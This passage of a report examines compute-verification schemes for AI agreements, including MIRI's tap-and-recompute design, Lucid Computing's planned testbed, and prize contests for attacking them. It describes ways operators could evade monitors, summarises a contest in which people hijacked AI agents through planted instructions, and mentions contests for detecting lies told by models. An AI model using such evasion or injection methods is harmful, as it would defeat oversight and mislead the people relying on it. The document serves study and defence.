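The two lowest limits depend mainly on assumptions about the operator. The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 assumes that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two neural-network layers the researchers measured, and they do not claim that all useful work uses that much. For covert training, it may be more realistic to assume only that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, since they doubt that an operator could train a leading model in the faster 8-bit one. This lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.66 without a rerun, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with a rerun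 at a known clock speed. Even 0.23 is about a week of full-speed work per chip each month.

These figures apply to one chip and come from its own energy counter. An outside meter would also record cooling and losses in the power supply, which adds uncertainty and raises the limit. The researchers have no equivalent formula for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to divide declared and hidden work among thousands of chips.

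## Testing a whole verification system on a working cluster

Each test described so far checked whether one kind of measurement could be fooled, on a few chips or in simulation. A real regime would install several checks together on machines that also serve customers, and a flaw in one check could disable another. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works, published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a design for a complete system that has not been built. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install a different system on 16 GPUs at a research institute and have a red team attack it.

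### How checks depend on one another

Recomputation misses any work the operator left out of its declaration, and a network tap can expose such work only on the cable it is attached to. Together they can catch undeclared work only if every cable leaving the servers has a tap, which an inspector has to confirm. If the inspector misses one cable, the operator can still cheat, even if the tap and the recomputation both pass every laboratory test.

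Testing each check separately would also miss the weakness created by parts the checks share. Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of evading each of three checks. If the checks are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of evading all three. But if all three send their results through one signing device, which the operator has a 5% chance of subverting, its chance of evading all three is at least 5%.

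If a single flag is enough to start an inquiry, three checks that each wrongly flag 1% of permitted work can together wrongly flag up to 3% of it. Requiring all three to agree makes false alarms rarer, but the operator can then avoid an inquiry by defeating just one check.

Finally, the verifier's devices sit inside the operator's building, close to model weights and customers' data. The operator will want to limit what the devices can read and send, and those limits may weaken the check.

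### Recording traffic without revealing it

Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies and the verifier is a rival government that would use the equipment to steal secrets if it could. The agreement may also ban certain uses of approved models, so knowing how much computation went into training isn't enough. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, which is far more than the detectors in the earlier studies were designed to provide.

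The system collects this evidence in four steps:

1. The two sides agree on a group of servers, such as a pod of a few hundred chips, and close it off so that data can enter and leave only over monitored links.
2. A tap on each link copies the traffic and computes a hash of each group of data packets. A hash is a short string calculated from the data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data.
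3. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits, so the verifier and the operator receive the same signal. The operator calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original data on site, or keeps what it needs to reproduce them exactly. It also writes a manifest, which declares what work each run of hashes belongs to.

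The operator has then committed to a record before it knows which parts the verifier will check. It can't substitute a more innocent-looking record later because the hashes wouldn't match. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, as it can with stored recordings of a GPU's current.

Cankaya proposes building the taps from fixed circuits with no software, which leaves little to attack. The taps send each hash without a timestamp, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information. Each side records the arrival time itself.

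This arrangement suits inference better than training. The prompts and answers passing in and out of a pod are small and show what the model was doing. A large training run exchanges gradients among thousands of chips, so the closed group might have to include the whole cluster. Otherwise the verifier would need taps on the much faster internal links, where Cankaya expects only random sampling to be practical.

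A covert training run that fits inside one pod would produce little traffic while it ran. The operator would still have to send the finished weights past the tap, or use the new model inside the pod and send out its answers. Either would create outgoing data that the declared work does not explain. The check therefore depends on explaining nearly all outgoing traffic, and Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is, since the same links also carry file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' data.

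### Recomputing a random sample

To check the record, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them to an isolated group of computers inside the data centre. The operator supplies the matching data. At least three computers then run the same checks separately: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. Each confirms that the data match the hashes and the manifest, reruns the computation, and checks the result against the rules. No information leaves the group unless all the computers agree, and the report they then send contains as little information as possible.

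An audit can fail in several ways, each with a different meaning. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, Cankaya proposes that they release nothing and that the disagreement be investigated. A dishonest verifier could cause disagreements on purpose, because each one reveals one bit of information. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

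The rerun has to match exactly. This is hard because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on details such as how many requests it is handling at once. The operator must therefore log these details so that the auditing computers can repeat the same order. If the verifier allowed small mismatches instead, the operator could use them to hide information in its outputs.

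Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed for this guarantee does not depend on the size of the data centre.

Cankaya gives an example in which zero-knowledge proofs replace the auditing room. These proofs let the operator show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one proof takes about 803 seconds on one GPU, so 100 GPUs can produce roughly 11,000 a day. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, this covers one request in 1.6 million. If no proof failed in a day, there would still be 95% confidence that less than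 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

This is a strong result for a rule about scale, because an operator that secretly ran a banned model on 1% of its requests would be caught almost at once. But 0.028% of 17 billion daily requests is nearly five million, and far fewer forbidden requests could defeat a ban on particular uses. If an operator sent 1,000 forbidden requests a day, the same audit would have about a one in five chance of sampling at least one of them in a year.

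Inspectors must also recognise a violation when they sample it. Rerunning a computation shows that the declared model gave the declared answer, but deciding whether that answer served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI programs as inspectors to make that decision. The formula assumes that they recognise every violation they check and that the taps recorded everything.

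### Physical security in place of shared chips

Cankaya's design uses simple optical parts to control what each side's computers can see, so it needs no digital device that both sides must trust. A splitter, for instance, can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Other parts let light travel in only one direction. When the verifier's device sends a result out of the building, the operator's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and may delay it by a random amount. This removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter then returns a copy to the verifier's device so it can check that the operator changed nothing.

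Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. In Cankaya's design, each party has a small, simple computer that it trusts, which directs a fast computer that it doesn't trust. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the output that the operator declared. Without that output to copy, a corrupted fast computer can match it only by doing the computation.

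All of this depends on guarding the building. Someone must continuously monitor who enters, what they touch, the taps' cables, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts, seals and sensors. Without these precautions, an operator could run a cable around the tap, and the cryptography would not detect it. The draft does not cover how to secure the equipment during manufacture and installation, though Cankaya accepts that a full specification must.

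Cankaya argues that the system need not be perfect, because a state that has signed an agreement wants to avoid being caught. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A check with a 5% chance of detection each month has a 46% chance over a year if the months are independent. As with the telemetry classifiers, they may not be. Cankaya notes that an operator could build a replica of the system and rehearse an attack in secret until it worked reliably. The same attack could then work on the real system every month.

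### Red-teaming on paper

Cankaya hopes "red-teaming on the drawing board" will improve the design before anyone attacks a built version. This means publishing the draft, with its assumptions stated and questions to specialists throughout, and asking readers to find its flaws. This review costs almost nothing and can catch an architectural mistake before engineers spend a year building the system. But it can't show whether a real tap drops packets under load or whether two supposedly independent computers share a bug.

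Several parts are not ready for a laboratory to attack. The filter that strips hidden messages from network traffic so far exists only as a reprogrammable switch, and nobody has built a hard-wired version. The setup in which untrusted computers check each other still needs engineering tests. The computers must also raise an alarm when they disagree, and Cankaya does not yet know which channel for it would be safe from a hostile state.

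The public comments on the draft focus on false alarms. One commenter doubted that a single detection would deter cheating if AI inspectors did the detecting, because they would flag a lot of innocent work and a cheat could persuade the verifier to ignore their flags. Another added that an operator could keep its violations small enough to look like ordinary errors, which a verifier used to false alarms would learn to dismiss. That commenter also complained that Cankaya had not answered the original point.

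The draft recognises that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray, and Cankaya wants tests to identify the usual causes and an agreed procedure for investigating them. But the draft leaves out what happens in an investigation, on the grounds that this is partly political. The commenters were right to object, because the false-alarm rate is a technical property of the system and limits what any procedure could conclude. Measuring that rate requires a working installation with ordinary customers.

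The most detailed technical exchange was about exact recomputation. One commenter argued that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break it, so operators would have to freeze their software stack or test it again after every update. The commenter predicted that operators would then move serious work to hardware outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and cited experiments. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it.

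That objection is weaker than the commenter suggested, because a verifier can rerun the training between two saved checkpoints instead of the whole run. Checking one such stretch still takes far more compute than checking a single inference request. Cankaya would start by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

Other readers asked about work beyond the monitored group of servers. Training spread over several data centres would send huge amounts of data over links that are hard to guard. Cankaya called such training an edge case that larger data centres will probably make unnecessary, and suggested sampling the links at random if operators insisted on training this way. Cankaya also answered the objection that a state could build data centres the verifier knows nothing about, calling it very important but outside the scope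 of the draft, and more political than technical.

One commenter argued that capturing every forward pass might be a good aim for later, but that the world first needed cheap, coarse monitoring based on telemetry that cloud providers already collect. In the commenter's view, a result of "possibly training" would be useful if it led to an inspection. This approach would rely mainly on the classifiers from the earlier studies, which Baker and colleagues treat as supplementary. It would also be subject to the classifiers' false alarms, with no recomputation to check which alarms were real.

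### The gap between algorithms and installations

Amodo Design, the company that hosted the two current-probe studies, has published a status report on the technologies that recomputation needs. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo reports significant progress on the algorithms but rates nearly everything needed to install them as behind. Four areas are "not on track": security of the recomputing machines, reporting of results, assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security with audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started.

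Lucid Computing uses these grades to justify its own project, and Amodo presents its work alongside Lucid's, so neither is a neutral source. But the pattern in the grades matches Cankaya's draft, where the mathematics of sampling is settled and most of the open questions are about cables, seals and alarms.

Engineers are working on some of the missing parts. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it is creating a pilot recomputation system. Amodo is also studying whether a passive splitter can copy the light from a data centre's fastest links without weakening the signal too much. Cankaya says the answer will determine whether taps on those internal links are affordable. At a workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with the unpredictable outputs described above. The research organisation FAR.AI's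 report on the event, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), lists the prototype among approaches to proving which model produced an answer.

Early trials of memory wiping may be less encouraging than estimates on paper. One optional part of Cankaya's design has the verifier fill all of a pod's memory with random data, much as Monfared and colleagues did with one GPU, so that no hidden program or model survives. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. In an online discussion, one commenter interpreted the results of Amodo's first test as showing that wiping a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

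### Lucid Computing's planned testbed

Lucid Computing intends to go from these separate parts to an installed and attacked system within 18 months. Its testbed will be inside a government-funded research institute, which it does not name, that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The company calls its goal an "attacked pilot", meaning a whole system on operating hardware that has handled live work and faced an outside red team. Its account describes plans and gives no test results.

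The first version adds equipment to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and tests three claims:

- *Where the computing happens.* A small control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the components, and gives the server an identity that the verifier can compare with its physical location.
- *How the chips are used.* The operator signs a job manifest, and the system compares it with telemetry, including power readings that the control board signs.
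- *Which model is loaded.* Protected areas of the processors and GPUs attest to the software and the model they are running.

Other devices limit and measure network traffic, but unlike those in the MIRI design, they don't record the traffic's contents. A computer inside the cluster, which Lucid calls the Assurance Node, compares all these signals with the manifest. It then issues a signed receipt linked to the previous one, so an operator can't delete one from the middle of the series unnoticed.

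A test on sixteen GPUs in two servers would be the first in this series to include traffic between machines, since the largest runs in the telemetry study used eight chips in one server. Including real users' work is a bigger improvement, because testers could then measure how often the detectors from the telemetry and probe studies would flag a data centre serving many customers, which those studies could not do. How useful the result is to AI companies will depend on what the users run, because a research cluster may do more simulation and small-scale training than a commercial inference service.

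Lucid builds and repairs the system, but the institute is in charge of the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. This separation removes a weakness of the earlier studies, in which the builders attacked their own detectors. The planned attacks also cover most of the ways to falsify evidence that those studies left out, such as altered firmware, forged attestation, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid and the institute will agree beforehand on how to publish the results, including failures.

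The institute is not a complete outsider, however, because it hosts the equipment and has an interest in the project going well. Lucid promises a competent, paid red team but does not state the team's size, budget or time on the system. The host has also agreed to the installation, whereas an unwilling operator might interfere while engineers are fitting the devices, before any test of the finished system begins.

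### What each acceptance target would show

Lucid Computing has set four targets for the system. Only one includes a number for accuracy, and none is a detection or false-alarm rate for covert training.

The first target is to estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10%, measured against benchmarks on the H100. Meeting it would show that the power readings and the conversion formula are sound for known, honest work. An operator might still be able to hide more than 10% of its computation, because Kimpson and colleagues found that operators can vary the energy per operation, whereas a benchmark is designed to behave the same way each time.

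Even for honest work, a 10% error matters more at a larger site. On 16 GPUs it equals 1.6 chips, far too few to train a leading model, but on 100,000 GPUs it equals 10,000 chips. Random errors on different chips would partly cancel in the total, but an error in the formula would affect every chip in the same direction. Lucid does not specify whether the 10% is an average or a maximum.

The second target is to detect an unauthorised change in a GPU's location. A pass would show that the system detects registered hardware being moved in the ways the red team tried. Lucid gives no distance, time limit or required success rate. These tests are slow, so there may be few of them. If the red team moved hardware ten times and the system detected every move, the true rate of missed moves could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The control board gives an identity to the server, so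 the testers would have to check separately whether someone could remove a GPU and leave the server in place. Tests on registered chips also can't rule out chips that the operator never registered.

The third target is detecting network traffic above an approved limit. This matters for training because gradients are much larger than text, and a pass would show that the equipment counts traffic correctly on the links it controls. How much protection this gives depends on the limit, which Lucid has not published. With a limit of one megabyte a second, for example, 86 gigabytes could leave in a day without an alarm, enough for the weights of a 40-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Traffic on a hidden route would not count towards the limit, so a pass would mean little unless the attacks on routing also fail.

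The last target is to repair every vulnerability found in testing that is rated "high" or "critical" under the standard system for cataloguing security flaws. This is sensible, but the target is easier to meet if a weak red team finds two serious flaws than if a strong one finds twenty. The ratings were also designed for ordinary computer security. A flaw that lets an operator submit yesterday's power readings might be a minor problem for most companies but defeat a verification system. The repaired system also needs another round of attacks, because a patch can fail or introduce a new flaw.

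A more informative target for the second claim would state what share of training hidden in live work the system must detect, and at what false-alarm rate. Lucid has set no goal for either rate, but it gives "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period" as an example of a claim to test, so the institute could measure both.

Lucid acknowledges most of the limits. It writes that the system is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It says the hardest part of scaling is the number of devices and confirming that each is properly installed.

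### Whether to trust the chips

The two designs disagree about how much a verifier can learn from a chip's own statements.

| | MIRI design | Lucid testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Hashes of all traffic entering and leaving | Attestation, signed power readings, traffic measurements |
| Test of the declaration | Rerun a random sample | Compare the signals with the job manifest |
| Contents of the traffic | Operator keeps them on site | Nobody copies or keeps them in full |
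| Trust in commercial chips | None required | One layer among several |
| Stage | Working paper | Planned for 16 GPUs |

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on chips that two rival states could both trust. A manufacturer can hide a malicious change so well that even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it, and the state that owns the data centre may control the manufacturer. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

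Lucid Computing uses attestation because commercial chips already provide it, and adds other checks so that a single failure does not defeat the whole system. Independent researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial attestation. The owner of a data centre also has physical access, so attestation is better evidence about a customer renting the chips than about the company or state that owns them.

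*AViD Workshop 2026* describes attestation as a practical way to prove which model is running. However, attestation requires trust in the chip's designer and in whoever manages the keys, and it gives limited protection against a sophisticated physical attack. It is probably not enough on its own against a state that controls the data centre. The report considers outside measurements more robust against some kinds of manipulation, but says current versions are mostly unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

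Under Cankaya's design, the verifier no longer has to trust an Nvidia chip, but it does have to trust guards, the inspection of optical parts, and the security of its own computers, which sit for years inside a rival's building. A real advantage is that fused glass is easier to check with a microscope than a processor is. Electronics laboratories cannot determine whether guards and inspectors can protect thousands of taps, because that depends on people and procedures.

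Lucid's design is vulnerable in a different place because its layers share components. The same control board identifies the server, checks the firmware and signs the power readings, and one Assurance Node compares all the evidence. An attacker who took over the board might falsify both the location and the power readings. An attacker who took over the node might produce valid receipts regardless of what the other devices reported.

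The testbed could measure how serious this is. The institute could give its red team stolen attestation keys at the start, then see whether the power readings and network measurements still contradicted a false manifest. It could repeat the exercise with the control board and then the Assurance Node. If the remaining layers detected the false manifest each time, Lucid would have good reason to use attestation as one layer. If a single stolen key defeated the whole system, the case for Cankaya's more laborious approach would be much stronger.

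## Open contests and prizes

Anyone can enter an open contest, whereas the institute that hosts Lucid Computing's testbed will decide who attacks it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have held or announced a prize contest in which entrants hide AI training from a verifier, or try to catch someone who does. Researchers have informally invited others to attack verification tools, and other organisers have run large contests against AI models and student contests on computer hardware. These invitations and contests give some idea of how a prize contest for compute verification would work.

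### Invitations, recordings and a hackathon

Rahman and Tajdari have come closest to an open contest. They released the code for the workloads in their telemetry study, including the disguised ones, and asked other researchers to publish new disguises that might defeat their classifier. They offered no prize and set no deadline or common test. Nobody counts failed attempts, so if no new disguise appears, we can't tell whether many teams tried and failed or none tried. Cankaya's request for specialists to find mistakes in the MIRI design has the same weakness.

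Anyone can use the published current-probe recordings to build a better detector. Far fewer people can take the attacker's side, because testing a new disguise requires a GPU and a similar probe. A forum post, *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, proposes that public computing clusters share measurements of known workloads as a common baseline. Such data could help measure false alarms. But operators who volunteer their data have no reason to hide anything, so the data would contain disguises only if someone added them on purpose.

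Two prizes have touched on the subject. Cankaya's *Are you secretly training AI?*, a four-week student project with no opposing team, assessed ways to uncover covert training. It won a prize for technical governance work on an AI governance course in August 2024. *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* was a global weekend hackathon that offered $2,000 in cash and interviews at Lucid Computing, MIRI and the research organisation Apart. One of its suggested projects was a tool to detect training runs above a regulatory threshold. In all five tracks, teams were asked to build something rather than to break another team's work.

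David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), considers the tools not ready to deploy. David disclaims expertise, but the gaps in the MIRI and Lucid designs support that view. A contest held now would have to use prototypes. This is a good stage to find flaws, but the results would provide limited evidence about finished equipment.

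### Contests against AI models

An AI agent is a model that can act through other software, such as email or a code editor. Attackers can hijack one by planting instructions in the material it reads. The company Gray Swan hosted a public contest in which over 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models this way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, analysed the data with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the entrants made more than 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. By comparison, Rahman and Tajdari's study contained 421 disguised runs.

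In the contest, many more attacks succeeded against some models than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. When researchers later tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten a robust model often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If the same is true of detectors of covert training, organisers would learn most by asking entrants to attack the best detector available. The earlier studies provide weak evidence of such a pattern, since the class of disguise that did best against telemetry also did best against the current probe, but that is only one class and two detectors.

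Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lasted about a month and had a prize pool of $171,800, funded by the UK institute and three AI companies. Experts from the British and American institutes judged the entries, and the organisers added new targets each week. Gray Swan ranked the models by the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chats. For the ten least robust models, this rate ranged from 4.06% to 6.49%, with at least 1,640 successful attacks on each model.

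Someone attacking a chatbot can keep trying, so an attack that works 4% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent. In compute verification, the first failure may expose an operator who experiments on the verifier's own equipment, so a 4% chance of success would deter most cheats unless they could rehearse on a private copy of that equipment. Organisers of a verification contest therefore have to decide whether entrants may practise, and publish that decision with the results.

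*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that recruited much more broadly. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran it online in September and October 2024 as part of ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST pilot programme. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. The format was capture-the-flag, in which entrants score by reaching set targets. Participants tried to make three language models break their rules as often as possible in three scenarios, which involved harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes by a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

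Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many attacks succeeded, so their account gives little evidence of how secure the models were. But Humane Intelligence chose the red team for a later event, at a security conference, from the exercise's 30 highest scorers. The host of a verification testbed could likewise run an open qualifier and reward the highest scorers with access to the hardware.

Scoring by the number of violations would work badly for compute verification, though, because an entrant could collect points for twenty small variations on one disguise. It would be better to pay the full amount for the first working attack of each class and much less for variations.

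### Student contests on hardware

CSAW is a student cybersecurity competition whose hardware contest has an organiser at New York University. In CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025), teams of up to four students used generative AI to add hardware Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits, to the design of an encryption component. The task had easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder ones earned more points. Automatic tests checked that each design still did its basic job. Judges then checked that teams had followed the rules and gave extra points for achievements such as creative use of AI.

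The prizes were modest. The winners, from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur, received a kit for hardware security experiments, and the third-place team received space on a shared chip production run. CSAW lists the winning teams but does not report how often the planted circuits went undetected, so the results rank the entrants but do not measure how well any defence worked.

The following year's edition, CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge* (2026), added physical equipment. Teams from universities in the United States and Canada had two weeks to compete remotely for places in a 24-hour final in New York, which used real circuit boards. The prize was a circuit board. The rules required teams to produce the malicious circuits with generative AI and barred them from writing the circuits themselves. The contest therefore tests what students can do with AI tools, and an engineer free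 to write circuits by hand might do better.

A verification contest could copy the remote qualifier, which saves scarce hardware for the entrants most likely to use it well. It would also need an automatic check of basic function similar to CSAW's. Organisers would have to confirm that a hidden training run had improved a model, for example by measuring the model's loss before and after, and that the declared inference had still reached users at the promised speed. Otherwise an entrant could win by evading the detector with a program that trained nothing.

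### Scarce hardware and secret methods

Attacking a verification system uses expensive GPUs, whereas attacking a chatbot takes little more than a keyboard. If each of the 250,000 attempts in the agent contest had taken five minutes on one GPU, they would have used about 21,000 GPU-hours, or nine days on 100 GPUs. If each had taken a day on an eight-GPU server, they would have used 48 million GPU-hours, or 200 days on 10,000 GPUs. A contest on hardware therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep them short.

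A contest with strict limits can still attract many entrants. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to train the best small language model, in which each entry was limited to ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips. More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks. Running every entry once would take about two weeks on a single server. OpenAI also reports that entrants bent the rules in inventive ways, and that their use of AI coding agents made submissions harder to review. Some rule-bending is useful in a verification contest, such as forging the verifier's readings, because it exposes a real weakness in the verification. The rules need to distinguish this in advance from tampering with the contest's scoring software, which exposes no such weakness.

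A contest also can't reproduce a state's resources. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a policy report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that a mock competition could hardly match the attacks leading states would mount against a real agreement. A state can spend years on one attack and may control the company that makes the chips. It can also use methods that no organiser could allow, such as blackmailing an employee. The report suggests that a panel of experts examine each system on paper for weaknesses to such attacks before anyone attacks the hardware.

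Contests are also unlikely to attract the most valuable attacks, because whoever finds one may gain more by keeping it secret or selling it. A state that entered a working attack would lose the use of it once the verifier fixed the flaw. A private researcher might earn more by selling the method to a government than by claiming the prize.

### Scoring hidden training

Short attempts save hardware, but they encourage organisers to score whether an attack escapes a single observation. A real training run has to escape for months and still produce a useful model. Suppose that the organisers instead score each attack by the amount of useful training it can be expected to hide:

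score = capacity used × share of throughput kept × chance of escaping detection

An entrant who uses 100 units of capacity, keeps half the normal throughput and has a 30% chance of escaping scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 15. The chance of escaping must cover the whole run. The table applies the rule to three invented attacks, each using 100 units of capacity and facing 24 checks.

| Attack | Throughput kept | Escapes one check | Escapes all 24 | Score |
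|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly idle | 5% | 99% | 79% | 3.9 |
| Moderate slowdown | 50% | 95% | 29% | 14.6 |
| Works on some models only | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20.0 |

In the top two rows, each check has an independent chance of catching the attack, so the chance of evading all 24 is the chance of evading one, raised to the 24th power. The attack in the bottom row evades every check on 40% of models and none on the rest.

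A contest that scored only single observations would rank these attacks in exactly the wrong order, with an attack that almost stops training in first place and the one that hides the most in last. Adding throughput to the score doesn't solve the problem, because the moderate slowdown would still beat the attack that works on some models, 47.5 to 20.

Even a score of 20 understates the danger of that attack, because an operator that had rehearsed it and knew its model was among the 40% would escape detection every time and score 50. Gargiulo and Kulp's current-probe study and the simulations of site power both found disguises that worked in some cases but not others.

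Under this rule, organisers should measure throughput as progress in learning, since Kimpson and colleagues found that a disguise can keep every chip busy while wasting much of the training data. They would also need many runs to estimate an attack's chance of escaping detection precisely. If an attack escaped in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true escape rate would be about 7% to 65%. With 100 units of capacity and half the throughput, its score could be anywhere from 3 to 33. Paying every attack that scores above a fixed level would therefore make more sense than awarding first prize on a difference of a few points.

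The organisers should also set the detector's false-alarm rate before the contest, because a detector that flags everything would give every attacker a score of zero. They should measure that rate on ordinary work that the detector's builders have not seen.

Entrants also have less to fear from being caught than a real operator does. In its call for research proposals, Longview Philanthropy uses a classification by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that separates overt adversaries, who care little about being caught, from covert ones, who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Longview thinks technical checks can be most effective against covert adversaries. A contest in which detection carries no penalty encourages entrants to behave like overt ones. Organisers could subtract points for each detection. With a penalty of 20 points, the attack that scored 15 would be worth 15 − 0.7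 × 20 = 1, and a cautious entrant would look for an attack less likely to be detected.

### Prizes, bounties and grants

A grant pays for work in advance, so the funder bears the loss if the work fails, whereas a prize leaves that loss with the entrants. A bounty pays for any valid flaw, with no closing date and usually no ranking. Prizes suit problems with a clear goal and no obvious best team, and they cost the funder little if nobody succeeds. They suit expensive experiments less well, because an entrant who must spend $50,000 on hardware for a one in ten chance of winning needs a prize of at least $500,000 to break even on average.

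*Federal Prize Competitions*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts 814 competitions run by US agencies between 2010 and 2020, with roughly $243 million in total prize money, an average of about $300,000 each. Federal spending on research and development over the same period was more than $1.3 trillion. The prize total excludes staff and infrastructure, which could cost more than the prizes in a contest that needs a secured GPU cluster.

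Small prizes can still work when the task needs little equipment. CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation* describes a 2020 government contest that produced three usable software products for reviewing licence agreements, for $20,000 in total. Some competitions also reward entrants with mentoring or access to federal laboratories. Time on a monitored cluster might be worth more than cash to someone who wants to attack a verification system, because it is otherwise hard to get.

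When hardware is expensive, funders can combine the methods. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race* describes a competition to build useful quantum computers, which the US Department of Energy announced in September 2026. Entrants can receive up to $1.5 million for early milestones before they compete for a share of $100 million. The department also plans to spend $45 million on a separate testbed laboratory to check what the machines can do. A verification contest could use milestone payments to cover attackers' hardware costs and offer a final prize for defeating the system.

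For a contest in detecting lies by AI models, Cadenza Labs (2026) asked red teams to apply with a proposal and then build sets of lies told by models, which blue teams would later compete to detect. A verification contest could similarly start with red teams recording disguised training on the organisers' hardware. Blue teams could then enter with only a computer, and the disguises would be new to their detectors. However, the red teams would finish before they could respond to any detector, so the contest would not test detectors against disguises adapted to evade them.

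EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest with a $50,000 prize pool. The contest ranked teams that could see inside the models separately from teams that could not, and entries won money only if they beat four existing methods. Compute verification contests would benefit from separate rankings for attackers with and without access to the detector's internals, because the difference in their scores would show how much protection a verifier gains from secrecy.

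*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between five university teams that built attacking programs and five that built safe coding assistants. When several attackers face several defences, organisers can tell a strong attack from a weak defence, which they can't do in a contest against a single detector.

A bounty makes most sense once verifiers have installed equipment, because every update can introduce new flaws and a bounty can stay open after a contest would have ended. It would have to pay far more than ordinary hardware bounties to compete with what a state might pay for the same flaw. Before the equipment is installed, grants seem the better way to fund attacks on hardware, with prizes for building detectors from shared recordings.

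### Proposals for verification contests

The Institute for Progress estimates that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. It proposes that CAISI co-lead a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fund research, provide testbeds and run prizes. A 2010 US law already lets federal agencies hold prize competitions and have private nonprofits run them, and philanthropists could fund them. The institute recommends both small prizes and a much larger "adversarial grand challenge".

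The small prizes would go to whoever credibly solved a well-defined problem, with no funding in advance and no continuous access to hardware. One suggested problem is to make cryptographic proofs about AI work faster. ZPrize, an industry-funded series of contests, is a precedent. It paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. If a gain of 11.3 times carried over to the example in Cankaya's design, a proof would take 71 seconds instead of 803, and 100 GPUs could check one request in about 140,000 instead of one in 1.6 million. The gain may not carry over to proofs about large AI models, but anyone can measure speed, and an opponent's new idea doesn't change the measurement.

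Another suggested problem, classifying workloads from telemetry, fits the format less well. The Institute for Progress says this may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything, so it wants the prizes to reward resistance to tampering. But entrants can't demonstrate such resistance without hardware to tamper with, which the small prizes would not provide. Classification may also be harder than the institute suggests. When Kimpson tried a rebuilt detector on another set of recordings, it labelled all the honest prompt processing as training. A prize for a detector that works at a site its builders have never seen would therefore be worthwhile even without attackers, and organizers could run it using only shared recordings.

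In the grand challenge, governments and AI companies would first say what kinds of agreement they might want. Teams, which could include national AI institutes and companies, would submit verification systems, and judges would choose the best. Each chosen team would receive a cluster drawing less than about a megawatt, a research budget and permission to do whatever it liked to its own machines. The teams would sign mock agreements, such as one that permits inference and bans large-scale training. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

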